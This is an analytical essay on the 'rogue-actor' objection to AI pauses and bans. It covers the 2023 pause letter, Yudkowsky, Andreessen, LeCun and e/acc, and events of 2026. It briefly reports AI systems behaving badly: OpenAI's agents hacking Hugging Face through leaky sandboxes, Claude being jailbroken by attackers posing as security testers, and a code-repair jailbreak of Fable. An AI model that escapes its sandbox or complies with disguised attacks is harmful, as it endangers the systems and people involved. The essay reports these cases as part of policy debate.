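# Accelerationists and Tech Leaders on Whether AI Bans Favour Bad Actors

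## The 2023 pause letter and the objection that bans favour bad actors

The rogue-actor objection is an argument against banning, pausing or restricting the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents say a ban would stop law-abiding developers, while criminals or hostile governments would keep going and end up with the better technology. People have long made similar arguments about guns and encryption. The objection spread in the AI debate in the spring of 2023, when a campaign group asked the leading laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

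The objection's best-known advocates include the investor Marc Andreessen, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. All of them think restrictions would leave AI in the wrong hands. Andreessen has focused heavily on China, while LeCun and e/acc worry more about a few large companies and the governments close to them.

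### What the pause letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, usually known as the pause letter, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology. Training is the costly stage in which a model learns from data, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released about a week before the letter's date. Under the proposal, labs could keep selling existing products and doing other research. If they did not agree to a pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

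The labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm, and a way to track large pools of computing power and model leaks.

The 2023 pause letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". A halt that only scrupulous labs observed would have failed that test, so the letter evidently anticipated the rogue-actor objection. But it gave no method for meeting the test and named no inspector. Its only answer to a lab that refused was government action, which is awkward when the labs are in several countries. In June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, the AI company Anthropic set the same condition, saying a credible slowdown would need labs in several countries to stop together and to verify that the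 others had stopped.

Nine days after the letter's date, Future of Life Institute staff suggested in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, since most researchers treat computation as a good proxy for a model's power. They also stressed that only a "very small pool of actors" could train such systems. They thought these companies might privately welcome a pause and be continuing only because their competitors were.

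One question in the FAQ is whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The answer, which does not mention China, is that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that is powerful, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable.

The claim about time is hard to reconcile with the staff's concession in the same document that the safeguards they want will "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Either the pause would end before the safeguards existed, or it would continue and give rivals the time that six months would not. The claim that nobody wins is stronger, but it will persuade only readers who already believe that such systems may escape their makers' control. Someone who expects them to obey will think that the country with the best one gains a great deal.

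No lab paused. Six months after the letter, The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed it, and that Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had never expected the companies to stop. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. By then the institute had turned to legislation. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Because no lab paused, the episode provides little evidence about whether rogue actors would exploit a pause.

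### Yudkowsky's indefinite halt

Opponents of the letter often respond to it alongside a much more drastic proposal from the same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, explained in TIME magazine why he had not signed the letter. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it".

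He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. The cap would fall over the years to offset improvements in training methods. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the signatories to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium.

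The pause letter asked a handful of labs to pause for months and did not mention force. Its reasoning also differs from Yudkowsky's. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Yudkowsky's position "intellectually consistent", although he rejects it, and said he was "deeply confused" by the people who had signed the letter.

The rogue-actor objection applies differently to the pause letter and to Yudkowsky's proposal. It is fair to ask how the pause would have covered a lab that declined to join. Yudkowsky had an answer to that, but his plan risks war and requires an alliance of states strong enough to police every data centre on Earth. Its critics therefore have more reason to worry about the states enforcing the ban than about anyone evading it.

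The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to prohibition. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The Center for AI Safety described the statement's signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Because the ban has no fixed end, it would give evaders much longer to work than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

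### The objection, premise by premise

The first replies to the pause letter came within days. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman tweeted that a shutdown "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up" and compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project while the Nazis worked on a bomb, according to Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Google and other technology companies, warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said much the same a week later.

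Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A ban on developing advanced AI stops only those who choose to obey it and those whom somebody can force to obey.
2. Some actors with the means to build or obtain advanced AI will not obey, and nobody can force them.
3. While everyone else stands still, these actors catch up or pull ahead.
4. The harm they do with that advantage is greater than the harm the ban prevents.
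5. **Therefore** the ban leaves the world worse off.

Premise 1 is close to a truism. The pause letter's condition that a pause be verifiable and include all key actors is meant to make premise 2 false. Yudkowsky's proposal to use airstrikes has the same aim but uses harsher means. The institute disputed premise 3 when it said that six months was too short to catch up.

Premise 4 gets the least attention, but the argument probably depends on it most. It is a comparison, and the short versions of the argument leave out one side. Ackman's tweet, for example, didn't address how dangerous the systems delayed by a pause might be. Anyone who thinks these systems could escape human control will see less difference between a good owner and a bad one, and Yudkowsky sees none. Those who consider such fears fantasy, as LeCun does, see almost no danger for a ban to prevent, so even a small gain to a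 rival is enough for them to reject it.

Prakash (2023) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* that Schmidt told an interviewer a pause "will simply benefit China", but also that worries about AI "could be understated". He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails instead. Like a pause, voluntary guardrails bind only the companies that adopt them, so his objection partly applies to his alternative too, although guardrails would presumably reduce those companies' lead by less.

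### Three kinds of bad actor

"Bad actors" can mean quite different people, and the argument changes with them.

In the criminal version of the objection, gangs and terrorists evade the ban. This version is the most intuitive, but it is the weakest against the pause letter. Training a system beyond GPT-4 took money, chips and staff that no gang had in 2023, so a criminal who wanted such a model had to steal it, get it through a leak or use it as an ordinary customer of whoever built it. If every capable lab had stopped, there would have been no new model to obtain. The criminal version is stronger against a ban on using or sharing existing models. It also gets stronger as training becomes cheaper, a trend that Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on training compute was meant to counter.

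Ackman and Schmidt had the rival-state version of the objection in mind. A government can afford the chips, and no foreign court can make it stop. The objection then depends largely on whether the rival would in fact race ahead. Within two weeks of the letter's appearance, China published draft rules that would require companies to pass an official security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Fortune (2023) cited the rules as evidence against Schmidt's prediction, since they showed China limiting itself. That is partly fair, but rules for public chatbots do not limit what a company or ministry may train in private, which a pause would have had to cover.

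In the concentration version, the danger comes from those who are still allowed to build AI, so nobody has to break the law. Restrictions usually come with licences or exemptions, which may go to state agencies or to incumbents, the companies that already lead the market and can afford the lawyers. Critics call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Premise 2 then becomes a claim about who gets an exemption.

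This complaint fits the pause poorly, since the pause would have stopped the leading labs, and the letter said that decisions about developing AI should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". The complaint applies better to the regulators, audits and certification that the letter also called for.

These versions of the objection are hard to combine. People who fear criminals or China expect the restriction to fail, whereas people who fear concentration expect it to work well enough to keep newcomers out. Both could be right about the same law if it bound a start-up in California but not a laboratory in Beijing. An advocate who wants to use both arguments has to say which developers the law would reach.

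### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Advocates of open-weight models often call them "open source". A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. GPT-4 was closed. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within weeks copies were circulating freely online.

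When the bad actors are criminals, it matters a lot whether a model is closed or downloadable. The company running a closed model may notice a fraudster using it, but a fraudster who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and no later ban will retrieve the copy. As the objectors point out, a pause on training therefore does nothing about weights already in circulation, but that is also a reason to be careful about releasing new ones.

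People who worry about rival states can argue for or against releasing model weights openly. A rival can get the results of expensive research for free from open American weights, which is a reason to build fast and keep the models closed. But if American companies release no open models, developers elsewhere may build on the rival's, and the rival gains influence through diffusion, the spread of AI capability to many people, companies and countries.

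In the concentration version of the objection, open weights are the remedy. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it and for what, and a rule against publishing weights would make that control permanent even if it did not slow training at all. The concern about criminals points to the opposite policy, since they could use published weights too. Anyone who warns that bans arm criminals and also wants every model's weights published needs to explain why criminals would gain less from those weights than everyone else.

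### The speakers

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He was a general partner there at the time of the pause letter and has remained a leading investor in AI.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In April 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was then releasing models openly, he likened the call for a pause to "obscurantism" in a public conversation. He has since left and founded AMI Labs. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) describes his work there on "world models", systems meant to predict the physical consequences of actions. He still dismisses the danger of human extinction, and professed "zero concerns" about it to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann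 LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the chip start-up Extropic, posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that he announced e/acc in May 2022, ten months before the pause letter. The movement wants AI built faster and spread widely, and in 2023 much of its energy came from dismay that technologists were calling for limits on their own work. Andreessen was among those who adopted the label. Its founders say they do not oppose making AI reliable. Concentrated power is one of the movement's main fears, and one founder, who posts as Bayeslord, said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

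### Later targets

Since 2023 opponents of regulation have turned the objection on measures that would have banned much less than the pause letter, or nothing at all:

- President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have obliged developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
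- In the slowdown proposals of autumn 2026, leaders of the labs themselves asked for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 but now wants companies, and later governments, to coordinate on limits to how fast AI advances, without halting the training of models. LeCun argued against the idea in Seoul that October, as 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported.

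## Marc Andreessen: a ban cannot be enforced and would help China

Andreessen (2023) made his full case against restricting AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, less than three months after the pause letter. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the 7,000-word essay on its website. Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

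Andreessen attacks "a ban on AI development" and mentions airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war in the same sentence, so he was probably thinking of Yudkowsky more than of the Future of Life Institute. He never names the institute's pause letter, and his essay does not address a halt limited to six months or to the largest training runs.

### The argument of the essay

Andreessen discusses five common fears about AI and rejects four. He considers the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error. AI, he argues, is mathematics and code that people own and control, and since it is not alive, it has no goals and will no more turn on its owners than a toaster will. He also asks what observation could prove the fear wrong. He worries less about hate speech and misinformation than about attempts to suppress them, because he thinks any system for restricting what AI may say will attract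 endless demands for more censorship. He does not expect mass unemployment, because machines that raise productivity also lower prices, and the money people save creates demand for new kinds of work. He also does not expect AI's owners to keep the gains to themselves, because they will earn the most by selling the technology to everyone on Earth.

The toaster comparison is weak because a chess program is not alive and has no desires either, but it still plays to win. People who fear advanced AI mostly worry about software that competently pursues the wrong objective. Andreessen's question about evidence is fairer, because in 2023 people with this worry had few experiments to cite. He dismisses these fears, so he, like LeCun, sees little that a ban could prevent.

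Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, but thinks a ban is the wrong response. Plutonium is hard to get, he argues, but AI is "math and code", and anyone can learn to build it from free courses and open-source software. To enforce a ban, a world government would have to monitor every computer and seize unauthorised GPUs, and he thinks that would leave no society to protect.

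Instead, he wants police and prosecutors to apply the laws that already forbid hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons. He says every misuse of AI he has heard suggested is already illegal. He also wants defenders to use AI for cybersecurity, biological defence and hunting terrorists. He recommends countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures that let people verify real ones.

Finally, Andreessen argues that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it. He believes the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its population and will spread that system abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. He wants the West to develop and adopt AI as fast as it can, a strategy he likens to Ronald Reagan's against the Soviet Union.

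He closes with a plan:

- Large AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments must not shield them from competition.
- Start-ups get the same freedom, with neither government help nor protected incumbents in their way.
- Open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments work with the private sector to build AI defences in every area where bad people might do harm.
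- Western companies, scientists and governments join forces to make their AI dominant worldwide, including inside China.

Most of this asks governments to stay out of the way. The item on China asks for something closer to national mobilisation.

### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen also explains calls for AI regulation using the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, which the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers liked it because they could profit from illegal sales. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers expect to make more money if regulation creates a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla) protected from start-ups and open source.

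He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger. Fortune (2023) reported that in a podcast the next month he acknowledged that some calls for AI regulation were legitimate, but said that people acting in bad faith had taken them over.

Andreessen's "bootleggers" are respectable companies that gain by complying with rules their competitors cannot afford. The analogy can mislead because real bootleggers gained from Prohibition by breaking it, much as a rogue actor would gain from an AI ban. His argument is the concentration version of the objection, which puts him closer to LeCun than his warnings about China suggest.

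Who profits from a regulation does not show whether it is needed. Andreessen concedes this and promises to judge the arguments on their merits, but he soon returns to motives, describing people paid to warn about AI as bootleggers and their movement as a cult. The same suspicion applies to him, since a16z invests in AI companies that may gain from light regulation. Ben Thompson, who shares much of his view of AI, began Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* by saying he is wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own investments. The Dodd-Frank example does not settle much either, because banks may have grown after the law for other reasons.

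### Keeping a lead in something nobody can contain

Andreessen's claim that AI cannot be contained is hard to reconcile with his claims about China. If AI is "like air", as he writes, the United States cannot expect to stay ahead for long. A lasting lead would require something about the best AI to be scarce.

He could reply that knowledge of AI spreads easily, but the chips, engineers and money needed to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) do not. A country with more of these could lead by moving faster, even if every discovery leaked within months. This reply fits the essay fairly well, since Andreessen wants the West to hurry and does not ask it to keep anything from China. It also gives him a good case against a halt by the United States alone, because a country whose lead depends on speed would lose it by stopping.

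But it undermines his claim about policing. If frontier models need scarce chips in large data centres, inspectors could concentrate on those sites and leave ordinary computers alone. Only a ban on all AI would require the world government described in the essay, and neither the pause letter nor Yudkowsky proposed such a ban. A narrower ban might still fail if a major power refused to join, or become dangerous if other countries tried to force it to. These objections are serious, but they concern relations between states and have little to do with the availability of free courses.

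His support for open source makes the lead even harder to keep, since Chinese laboratories can use American weights too. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in 2024 why open-source AI in particular mattered for national security, one reason he gave was that it is "really hard to do security without open source" (Cowen, 2024, *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*). That may be true of finding flaws in software, but it does not address what a rival could do with a capable model.

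Andreessen answered more directly on X that March, writing that he assumed China was already getting nightly downloads of American labs' research and code. If he is right, publishing a model gives China little that it lacks, and the US has little technical lead to lose by pausing.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with larger and more expensive American ones, Andreessen called it America's "Sputnik moment", according to Semafor. His partner Anjney Midha concluded that Chinese developers would not slow down if the West did. DeepSeek's success is decent evidence that Chinese labs can keep up, but weaker evidence that they would race ahead under a joint limit, because they had not been offered one.

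### Crimes that are too late to punish

Relying on existing law makes sense for fraud or theft because the victim survives, investigators can follow the money, and the prospect of prison deters many people. But an engineered virus might kill a great many people before anyone identified its maker, and a terrorist who is willing to die has little to fear from a court. Governments therefore act before an attack. The United States makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, and it restricts who may handle the most dangerous pathogens.

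Andreessen would presumably say that a state can lock up pathogens and plutonium because they are physical, but can't lock up code. That distinction is fair for published models, but it shows only that control would be difficult, and punishment alone may not be enough.

Andreessen puts preventing crimes ahead of prosecuting them, and he expects AI to make that prevention possible. He is confident partly because he thinks people will own and control their AI. But controlling one AI system does not protect a person from a weapon that a stranger designs with another, so much depends on whether defenders can work as quickly as attackers.

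Microsoft's experience in spring 2026 is some evidence on this. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In April alone, it found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica investigation carried by Techdirt. Managers told staff to assume that the rest of the world would have caught up by 31 May. In mid-May, Microsoft still had not patched most of the hundreds of serious bugs that Mythos had found across its popular products.

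This is the defensive use that Andreessen recommends, and it helped. It also depended on Anthropic withholding the model from nearly everyone else. If the company had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws at the same time. Defending against biological attacks would probably be harder, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

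### From the essay to lobbying

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their safety tests, disclose very large models and tell the government how they protected them, according to Bored Reading's summary. In November Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, published a letter to Biden, also signed by LeCun, warning that the order could restrict open-source AI. The order banned no model, so the letter's argument depended on how the reporting rules might burden small developers and what the rules might lead to.

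The following summer, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) broadened the firm's platform, calling bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups and tying them to American technological supremacy. The same month, both men backed Donald Trump for president. In a podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Ben Horowitz praised Trump's view that AI is frightening but that the United States has to win, because a world in which China won would be very bad. He also mocked Biden's White House for believing that only a few companies could build large models, and for apparently never having heard of distillation. Chinese labs can also use this technique, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

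The firm's campaign against SB 1047, the California safety bill, used a different argument. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado called the bill the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals then before American legislatures because it would make developers liable for harm. He said such liability was "maybe" worth having for AI, but that it broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy.

This complaint has little to do with rogue actors. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. The complaint is stronger for start-ups that build on other companies' open models, because a company such as Meta might stop publishing weights if courts could hold it responsible for what strangers did with them.

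After Trump took office, the firm again put China at the centre of its case. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, welcomed Washington's shift from "pause AI" to winning the race, and gave China's rapid progress as one cause. They praised the administration's AI Action Plan for supporting open source, which they thought earlier critics had wrongly compared to nuclear weapons.

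In February 2026, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), Andreessen discussed how open source complicates the contest with China, where companies were producing competitive models at a fraction of American costs. This suggests a case for American open models, because if good Chinese models are free to download, restricting American ones will not keep such models out of anyone's hands. The argument works best for models no better than those already available, since a much more capable one would give criminals and rivals something new.

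### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Trump administration then restricted AI more abruptly than Biden had. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls and that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

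Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other public models could do the same.

The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Anthropic began restoring its users' access to both models on 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

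One letter switched off a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and this did not require a world government. In *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus compared the order to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which campaigners defeated by printing the code in a book. The comparison fits open-weight models much better than Fable and Mythos, which are closed. Andreessen's claim that nobody can contain AI does not hold for a closed model whose owner obeys the law.

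His worry about China has more support here. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy, found it baffling that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britons from using American models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations favoured targeted controls on access to models but called the ban on foreign nationals in the United States "absurd". Both thought the government was restraining American companies while helping their main rival. But they were objecting to a poorly targeted restriction, and McGuire wanted tighter controls on chips.

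The episode does not fit Andreessen's "Baptists and Bootleggers" theory well. Anthropic had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models under a fair and open legal process. The theory predicts that it would profit from regulation, but it lost its best products. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a possibility closer to the theory. He wrote that if the order followed a rival company's report of a jailbreak, AI companies might end up testing each other's models before the government allowed their release.

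Andreessen, who was by then advising Trump on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded with satire. According to Coinlive, his long post on X set an exaggerated case against AI regulation beside an equally exaggerated case for it and reached no single conclusion. At the end of June, Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that he had heard only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. Masnick overlooked the post, but his criticism had some basis, because he could find no sign that either man regretted backing Trump, although the administration had gone well beyond the Biden policies they had opposed.

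The order also seemed to strengthen the case for open models, which officials cannot switch off. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, so most customers had little reason to rebuild their products around another model. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, had predicted that the ban would end quickly and leave more people wanting Fable.

Open models made clearer gains in Washington. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied for them that summer, fearing that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, according to a report quoted by Techdirt. In August the administration briefed companies on a voluntary scheme that lets developers submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The scheme reportedly excludes open models. The White House has kept the testing criteria secret, and some critics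 expect this to favour larger companies.

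## Yann LeCun and e/acc: restrictions would leave AI to a few companies and states

Yann LeCun and the founders of e/acc worry that restrictions on AI would succeed in holding back newcomers, universities and smaller countries, and so leave AI to the companies and governments that wrote the rules or won exemptions from them. Andreessen makes a similar complaint in his passage on "Baptists and Bootleggers".

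### LeCun in 2023

LeCun first answered the pause letter with a joke on Twitter, in which the Catholic Church of 1440 called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press because commoners might read the Bible for themselves. On 7 April 2023 he discussed the letter on YouTube with Andrew Ng, the founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reported that both called a pause "premature". In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun says it is very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to give them good objectives.

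He has repeatedly compared AI to the printing press since then. The comparison suits AI that spreads knowledge, but some AI systems can also break into computers, which no book can do. LeCun has also acknowledged that printing brought Europe two centuries of religious conflict, so even a technology that society was right to keep did serious harm.

That October he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research would lead to regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He blamed a "superiority complex" at companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely. In a post described in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for favourable rules under the guise of safety. He thought Geoffrey Hinton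 and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, were helping the lobbyists by spreading fear.

Meta, then LeCun's employer, also had a commercial interest. It was giving its Llama models away and could hope to earn money from services built around them, much as Google does with Android. LeCun has kept making the same argument since leaving Meta, which is some reason to think he believes it.

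### The 2026 United Nations keynote

LeCun made the argument more fully in a keynote at UN Open Source Week in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). People increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of consulting a primary source, and he expects devices such as smart glasses to keep an assistant with them all day. Every AI system is biased in some way, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, their biases will shape what everyone reads. He thinks languages, cultures and democracy will suffer as a result. Most countries cannot afford to build a competitive model, so they need open models that they can adapt, and a ban on open models would take that option away.

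Most of this is plausible, but his claim that open models are the only way to keep assistants diverse is doubtful. He says people need many assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Democracies usually protect press variety through competition law, limits on ownership and public broadcasters, and similar measures could work for closed assistants. Open models would still help by making it much cheaper to start a new assistant.

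LeCun also told the UN that the victory of open platforms was "inevitable". He recalled that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, but that within a few years cheap hardware running open-source software had replaced them. If market forces are strong enough to make open platforms inevitable, regulation is less of a threat than he suggests.

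The concentration that LeCun fears can also result from ordinary business decisions, including Meta's. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to publish Llama 2 after LeCun and a colleague, Andrew Bosworth, argued for it in weekly leadership debates, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Meta has since "clammed up", though no ban forced it to, and Chinese labs now lead in open models.

### Project Tapestry

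LeCun's alternative is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI. Each participating country, university or company would digitise its own cultural material and train a copy of a shared model on it. Participants would keep the material on their own computers and share only the trained parameters, which the project would combine into one global model that anyone could adapt.

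The first workshop, in Paris in May 2026, drew participants from several EU countries, Britain, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, as well as chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. LeCun believes the project could overtake the proprietary systems. But participants must supply their own resources, and CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) points out that this kind of training still needs trusted coordination, secure cloud computing and steady investment. In the same keynote, LeCun conceded that many countries had perhaps already lost the race to build large language models, which need enormous computing power. He is more hopeful about their chances in the next generation of AI, which his own company is working on.

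Only some restrictions would hurt Tapestry. The pause proposed in 2023 would have stopped the leading developers while letting everyone else catch up with GPT-4, which is close to what LeCun wants. A permanent cap on training would be worse for him, because Tapestry could then never overtake the best existing models. A ban on publishing weights would defeat the project's purpose, whatever the size of the model.

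### Regulating applications and not research

In January 2026 LeCun gave evidence to a group of British parliamentarians. He told them, "Do not regulate research and development," arguing that such regulation creates "regulatory capture by big tech". He does want regulation of AI deployments that may seriously affect people's rights.

LeCun's proposal to regulate applications of AI rather than research works well for a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants. The rule is much less clear for open-weight models, because publishing the weights both shares research and gives everyone the model. After that, a rule about applications restrains the bank but not a criminal who has downloaded the same file, so LeCun's own proposal is open to the rogue-actor objection.

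Research can also do harm before there is any product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run untrusted software. If he is right, a minimum standard for sandboxes would be a sensible regulation of research and development.

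### Criminals, China and the hacking report

LeCun disagrees with Andreessen about criminals and China. Andreessen takes misuse seriously and wants the police and better defences to deal with it. LeCun told the UN that the dangers from hackers and makers of bioweapons were "very widely overstated". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls concentrated power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". If he is right, open models are worth publishing even if some criminals use them.

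LeCun gave the UN little evidence for this claim, and one of his concessions counts against it. He thinks language models are "not very smart" except in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Much of hacking is coding, and an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. His view therefore implies that hacking is among the things these models do best.

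Andreessen wants the West to dominate AI, whereas LeCun told the British parliamentarians that neither the United States nor China should. When DeepSeek released its model in 2025, he wrote that open source was catching up with closed models, rather than China with America, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026). Openness lets every lab build on the others' work. On this view, American companies that keep their research secret slow down the West, while China gains influence by publishing the best open models. That is a good argument against secrecy as a way of staying ahead, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears a hostile government, because that government can download the models too.

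In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attack as legitimate security testing. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. When Senator Chris Murphy cited the report as a reason to regulate AI urgently, LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He called such studies dubious and said their purpose was to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

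Scepticism was reasonable, because Anthropic had published few technical details that outsiders could check. The report was also an odd argument against open models, because the hackers had used a closed one, and keeping its weights secret had not kept it from a hostile state. But Anthropic had noticed the attack and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

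### LeCun's attacks on Anthropic in autumn 2026

LeCun opposed the slowdown proposals of autumn 2026 for much the same reasons. On 22 November he wrote on X that Dario Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning printing in Arabic to control doctrine, according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026).

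LeCun has a point that GPT-2 was a false alarm. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first withheld the full model for fear that it would flood the internet with fake news. Researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of its output at 6.91 out of ten, compared with 6.72 for a model half its size, according to 观察者网. But the GPT-2 case is weak evidence about a far more capable model such as Mythos.

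LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's July 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which Amodei correctly warned that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models, but it has supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, which could include open ones, so LeCun's worry about the policy has some basis.

LeCun's account of Amodei's motives is harder to follow. He has accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to stay in control, but he also told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes the warnings. LeCun also described talk of AI killing everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That would make it a strange way to attract customers, though it might still persuade regulators.

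### e/acc before the pause letter

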